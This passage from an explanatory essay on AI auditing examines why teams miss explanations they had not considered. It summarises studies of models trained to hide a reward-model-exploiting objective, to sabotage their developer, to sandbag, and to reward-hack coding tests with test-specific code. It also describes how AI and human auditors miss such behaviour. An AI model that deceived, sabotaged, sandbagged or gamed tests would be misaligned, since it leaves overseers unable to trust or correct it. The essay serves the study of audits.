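The expert testers had noticed something that the other tests missed, but had not identified it as sycophancy. Their unease resembled a failed predictive check, which shows that something is wrong but not what. OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give such a warning when its other results were good.

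### How far the analogy with a learner goes

Research teams and the learners they build share some faults. In the fault-tree experiments, participants assigned the listed causes probability that belonged to missing ones, just as a learner does with its candidate hypotheses. Wason's students chose tests based on their current guess, and a learner that designs its own experiments can do the same. Colleagues who agree may all have made the same mistake, and so may several copies of a model trained in the same way. A team that keeps repeating an unsuitable test will only grow more confident in the result.

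However, a research team has no fixed list of explanations. We can list every candidate the conjunction learner has and calculate the lowest error any of them can reach, but nobody can do this for a team. If no one on the team proposes an explanation, we usually can't tell whether they were unable to conceive of it, dismissed it or would have found it with another week's thought. Theorems about where a posterior settles don't apply either, because the team's set of explanations can change at any time.

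People can add new explanations to the ones they are considering when they see something strange. Evans's team did not start with the idea that training a model on insecure code would make it broadly malicious. They saw odd answers, proposed that the model was broken, and used controls to test that idea against others. A learner limited to a fixed list of explanations could not have added a new one. Some AI systems can also propose new explanations, so the difference depends more on whether the list is open than on whether the learner is a person or a machine.

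Unlike a learner with a single posterior, a company also has its knowledge spread among its members, so one group may be studying a risk while another approves a launch without testing for it. For example, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not become part of its launch process. In such cases, the company needs to get an existing idea to the right people more than it needs a new one.

Incentives also matter, and Bayes' rule doesn't account for them. Employees may have reasons to keep a doubt to themselves, and companies benefit from releasing products. In its account, OpenAI says it launched because users responded positively. The account doesn't discuss deadlines or competition, so it is little help in judging whether those played a part. Better methods for generating hypotheses won't help if a team knows about a problem and launches anyway.

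### Hindsight and selection

Any account written after a failure makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it more probable than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they had not known it.

OpenAI's expert testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose testers express unease about 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, and one update in 20 is bad. An update that makes them uneasy then has only a 14% chance of being bad. That may still be high enough to delay a launch, but the warning is much weaker evidence than it seems in retrospect. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, too few to estimate these rates well. The company also missed warning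 signs before an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight".

Emergent misalignment now also looks more predictable. Before training a model on harmful data, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared its internal activity on test prompts with its activity on that data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

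This is an advance in predicting which prompts will produce bad answers. But Li and colleagues already knew the effect existed, selected prompts that a model could answer maliciously, and reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest. Someone in 2024 could have calculated the same distances, but would first have needed a reason to look for malicious answers to ordinary questions. The study therefore doesn't show that the experts in the survey should have foreseen the effect.

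The effect's apparent size also depends on what researchers choose to measure and show. The original model gave misaligned answers to about 6% of a preregistered set of questions, and to 20% of a set chosen because the effect was strong there. Evans told AXRP that the team had picked some of the more colorful answers for the paper's figures, though it put many more online. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about a follow-up study, objected that the headline results relied on hand-selected questions. Even 6% is a striking change, since GPT-4o before finetuning gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. But an expert who predicted "hardly any effect" was further off on the selected questions than on the preregistered ones.

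Later work suggests that researchers can overlook ordinary explanations for their results as well as surprising ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure the misbehavior almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can make a loss of ability look like a change in behavior.

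Selection bias makes it hard to tell how common these failures are. Emergent misalignment became well known partly because it was surprising, and Slovic and colleagues chose Browns Ferry because its safety systems had failed. If experts correctly predicted 95% of 1,000 experiments, they would be wrong about 50, and a survey about one of those 50 would make their judgment look poor. Wen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing many pairs of ideas, but they took the pairs from published papers, which leave out many ideas that failed. To make a fair estimate, researchers would need to list the experiments before anyone knew the results and record each team's explanations and predictions at the start.

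## How can a team find what it has not thought of?

A team can look for explanations it hasn't considered by asking people or AI systems with different ideas to examine the same system, or by following a procedure that makes it consider cases it would otherwise skip. The clearest measurements of how well these methods work come from blind audits, in which one group plants a flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

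### Blind audits with planted flaws

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of its language model, Claude, to have a hidden objective. Four teams of researchers then tried to identify it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the experiment. The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not people would like the results. Marks and his colleagues made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They taught the model about these biases, trained it to exploit them, and then trained it to hide its objective when asked about it.

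In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on an openly available model. They first trained it on invented documents that described the biases, then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but a few of them. The model came to exploit the remaining biases too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate bias would have missed that objective.

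Three of Marks's four teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed despite a long effort. VentureBeat describes two of the techniques. In one, researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, which sometimes revealed the objective that the model had learned not to reveal when writing as the assistant. The other used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. According to a commentary from United Nations University, the autoencoders helped the teams link the model's odd behavior to training documents about reward-model biases.

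The result supports giving auditors more access. But only one team lacked this access, and it had neither the weights nor the data, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered. The data were also unusually helpful, because the invented documents explained the biases in plain language. A flaw that developers create by accident would rarely come with a written description of its cause.

Blind audits can fail. In one reported by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

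### What a planted flaw can't test

The designers of a blind audit can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. The audit can therefore measure how well auditors find those kinds, but not how many other kinds exist.

The auditors also know that there may be something to find, and often what kind of thing it is. In one experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an AI auditor was told in advance that the model had secret knowledge of the user's gender, and only had to guess which. Nobody gave OpenAI's testers a similar hint about flattery before the GPT-4o update.

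Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors look for a hidden goal and find none, "that will provide some assurance". How much assurance depends on how often they would find a real one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, and the auditors never raise false alarms. If they would find such a flaw 75% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 6%. If they find 75% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones, it lowers the chance only to about 17%. A team that assumed the 75% rate also applied to natural flaws would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of almost three.

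### AI auditors that invent their own scenarios

Planted flaws also make it possible to test AI auditors, which can explore far more situations than a human team. A widely used tool is Anthropic's Petri. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, explain how it works:

1. A person writes a short instruction that names a behavior or a kind of situation to explore.
2. One language model, the auditor, makes up a scenario and plays every part in it except that of the model under test. It writes the user's messages and the results of any software tools.
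3. The model under test responds, and the auditor adapts the scenario to its responses.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behavior appeared.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audits would catch a model that was sabotaging the company. They trained three models to sabotage it, without training them to hide the sabotage, and added two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 instructions. A researcher who normally does these audits then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

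The AI auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor had created situations that produced clear evidence against the other two, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But all five models behaved somewhat erratically, so a few transcripts showing sabotage hardly changed the averages, and the overall reports left them out. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

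In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behavior, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 52% to 58%, depending on the type of prompt, when another model wrote a variety of prompts for it.

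Giving the investigator Petri's transcripts lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%. The investigator found deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but a concern for animal welfare less often (in 37, down from 60). Petri's standard instructions mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so they cover few of the 14 behaviors. Petri also narrowed the list of explanations that investigators considered. After reading its summaries, they questioned the model only about a third as much, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

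Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that investigators can easily check a hypothesis but struggle to come up with the right one. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigators took this for flattery.

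An earlier Anthropic project had a similar problem, with agents fixing on their first idea. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave AI agents the task that Marks's human teams had faced. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this task while developing the agents, so the agents may do less well on a new task.

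### How much the auditor's instructions matter

Slater and colleagues tested how much an audit's result depends on the material that the auditor receives. Their auditors looked for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Some auditors received a real codebase to make their scenarios more realistic. Others received transcripts of the tested model on an existing benchmark for the same behavior, along with the benchmark's abstract. Judges scored each audit from 1 (no reward hacking) to 10:

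| Auditor | Model under test | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score ranges from 1.3 to 9.1, although the model never changed. The abstract alone, without the transcripts, produced most of the increase. A short description of how someone else had tested for reward hacking apparently gave the auditors an idea they had not had on their own. The effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the behavior differently, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors they studied.

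The effect of the codebase is harder to interpret. It may have limited the auditor's imagination, in which case a team should distrust the low scores. Or the tested models may behave better in realistic settings, in which case a team should trust the low scores more than the others. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that such material made audits much harder to tell from real use without significantly changing the rate of reward hacking. When Slater and colleagues repeated the test with that study's scenarios, their own judges gave lower scores in three of four pairings, but the original yes/no grading showed no significant difference.

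### False alarms

A test of an auditor also needs models with nothing to find, because an auditor that always reports a problem will never miss one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) included two such models in one experiment. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 50 of a model's answers and either described the model's hidden trait or concluded that the model had none. For the two models without a planted trait, it concluded that there was none in only 18% and 8% of trials.

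The questioning caused much of the problem. In those trials, the models had instructions not to deny having a goal, so they made one up, usually keeping users engaged. With two less forceful prompts, the auditor cleared one of the models in 49% and 53% of trials, which still means false alarms about half the time. If only one model in ten has a hidden trait, an auditor that detects every one but also reports a trait in half of the others will be right in only 18% of its reports of a hidden trait.

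### People working with AI

AI can also suggest ideas to human auditors and leave the judgment to them. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 students, most of whom had never tried to find faults in an AI system. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping assistant without help and another 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested messages to send, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. Half of the students used the tools first, and half used them second.

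With help, students tried an average of 3.3 distinct attack strategies each, up from 2.5, and the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Results varied a lot between students, and 35 of the 71 had no success in either condition. The number of failure types each student covered hardly changed (2.4 and 2.6).

As a group, the students reached every strategy and every type of failure on the researchers' lists even without AI help. The AI tools spread known strategies among more people, so the median strategy had 21.5 users instead of 10. This is useful for a small team, whose members might otherwise all try the same two strategies. But the study used a fixed list of eight types of failure, so it can't show whether AI help leads people to types that weren't on it.

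The AI's help also had drawbacks. Six students described getting stuck on the style of its suggestions, and one wrote that seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". The tool for detecting failures flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, although Park and colleagues counted only 51 as successful attacks. When the tool flagged a failure, students chose the same category as the tool 96% of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. A team that wants independent human judgment could have people write down their own view before they see the AI's.

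### Recording predictions and counting surprises

A team can test its own list of explanations by writing down predictions before each experiment. Members give a probability to each outcome they can think of and to "something else", then record what happened. Suppose a team gives "something else" 5% each time. In 40 unrelated experiments, it should come up about twice. If it comes up eight times, the team's list is too short, because that would happen less than once in a thousand such series if 5% were right. Like other predictive checks, this one doesn't identify what is missing. It also works only if the team describes the listed outcomes precisely enough that a surprise can't pass for one of them.

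Written predictions make failures harder to explain away. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on a written plan before the results are known. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, but a gap this large suggests that many failed predictions normally go unpublished.

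Scientists who notice a surprise don't necessarily learn from it. In 2004, Jonathan Fugelsang, Kevin Dunbar and colleagues reported that more than half of some 400 results discussed at molecular biology lab meetings contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first attributed most of these surprises to problems with their methods, and became more willing to revise a theory when a surprise recurred. Blaming the method first is often reasonable, because many odd results are mistakes. A shared prediction log would help a team see that three people had each dismissed the same odd result. No controlled study seems to have tested whether such logs help AI teams find explanations they had missed.

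### Several teams with the same data

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams of researchers analyzed the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams chose their methods independently, then commented on one another's plans and could revise their own. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players, relative to the lightest-skinned, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the variation in the estimates.

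A single team would have reported one of these estimates, usually with a margin of error that didn't account for the other reasonable analyses. Comparing several teams' analyses can therefore reveal choices each team made without noticing, but it can't reveal what the data leave out. The dataset didn't describe the fouls, for example, so no team could check whether referees were treating similar fouls differently, and agreement among the teams would not have settled the question.

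Comparing the teams' choices also may not explain why their results differ. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Breznau's group recorded every decision they could identify in each team's analysis, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

### Premortems and hazard analysis

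Multi-team analysis takes a lot of work, but a premortem takes about an hour. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each member writes down reasons for the failure alone. The members then take turns reading out one reason each until they have listed them all, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. People can mention doubts without seeming disloyal because everyone has been told to assume the project failed. Writing alone first also means that early speakers can't influence what the others write.

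Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. That overstates the study, which examined the number and kind of reasons people gave but did not check them against what later happened. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who used other ways of criticizing it. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that the premortem found the real weaknesses. There seem to be no measurements for AI projects.

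Hazard analysis relies less on what comes to mind. Chemical engineers developed one method, the hazard and operability study, in the 1960s. A team goes through each part of a plant and applies a fixed set of words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to what that part should do. For a pipe, the team would use "reverse" to ask what would happen if the liquid flowed backward. In Nancy Leveson's more recent method, STPA, a team asks how each command that a controller can give could cause harm if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

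Both methods could be applied to training a language model. A team that asked what "more" would mean for a reward based on users' ratings might consider a model that wins more approval than its answers deserve, which leads directly to the idea of flattery. However, this example is easy to construct now that flattery is a known problem.

The answers to a fixed set of questions still depend heavily on who answers them. Nada Shebl and colleagues (2009) had two hospital groups analyze the use of the same two antibiotics with failure mode and effects analysis, a related method that lists the ways each step can fail. Only about 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both groups' lists. Each group missed many problems that the other found, so a second group can add a great deal when it thinks differently from the first.

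### When a second reviewer adds little

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each of two reviewers finds 70 of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 30 flaws that the first one missed, so only 9 remain. Suppose instead that the same 20 flaws would not occur to either reviewer, and that each misses 10 of the other 80 at random. Each still finds 70, but together they leave about 21, and ten such reviewers would leave at least 20.

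In general, if each reviewer misses a flaw with probability q, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.3, both reviewers miss 9% of the flaws when ρ = 0 and 30% when ρ = 1. In the example with shared blind spots, ρ is about 0.58. A less skilled second reviewer can therefore be the better choice if their errors are independent of the first reviewer's. Such a reviewer would leave 15% of the flaws undetected even if they found only half of them on their own.

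Shared blind spots also make a review look more complete than it is. A standard way to estimate the total number of flaws is to multiply the numbers each reviewer found and divide by the number both found. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, they find 49 of the same flaws, and the estimate is 70 × 70/49 = 100, which is correct. With the shared blind spot, they find about 61 of the same flaws, and the estimate is 80. The team would conclude that about one flaw was left to find, when there were 21. Like the Good–Turing estimate, this method cannot account for flaws that no reviewer could recognize.

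People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so different people got them wrong.

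This problem may be worse among AI reviewers, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Park and colleagues raise the same concern about AI tools that attack other AI systems. Their study can't address it, because the tools and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

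Much of an AI auditor's failure may come from pursuing an unlucky line of inquiry, which differs from run to run. The increase from 13% to 42% when Bricken and colleagues pooled many agents supports this. Running more copies of one model can therefore help if any of them might have the right idea, but not if none would.

Another reply is that models differ in what they find. Without extra material, Slater and colleagues' GPT-5.6 auditor got a reward hacking score of 1.7 from Grok 4.5, while a Grok 4.5 auditor got 4.8 from the same model. The auditor that shared the tested model's training was more successful there. For sycophancy, the GPT-5.6 auditor did better, with an average score of 3.4 compared with Grok's 2.4. Since neither model would be the right choice for every audit, using both would reveal more than using either one twice.

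Defenders of AI review can also argue for using many varied reviewers, since only one needs to have the right idea if the others can check it. This is a good argument, but it depends on the checking, because false alarms add up across reviewers as they do across statistical tests.

A team can measure how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting flaws and recording which ones each reviewer misses. It can then judge a new reviewer by the share it finds of the flaws that the existing reviewers missed. A reviewer with a high overall score may find almost none of these.
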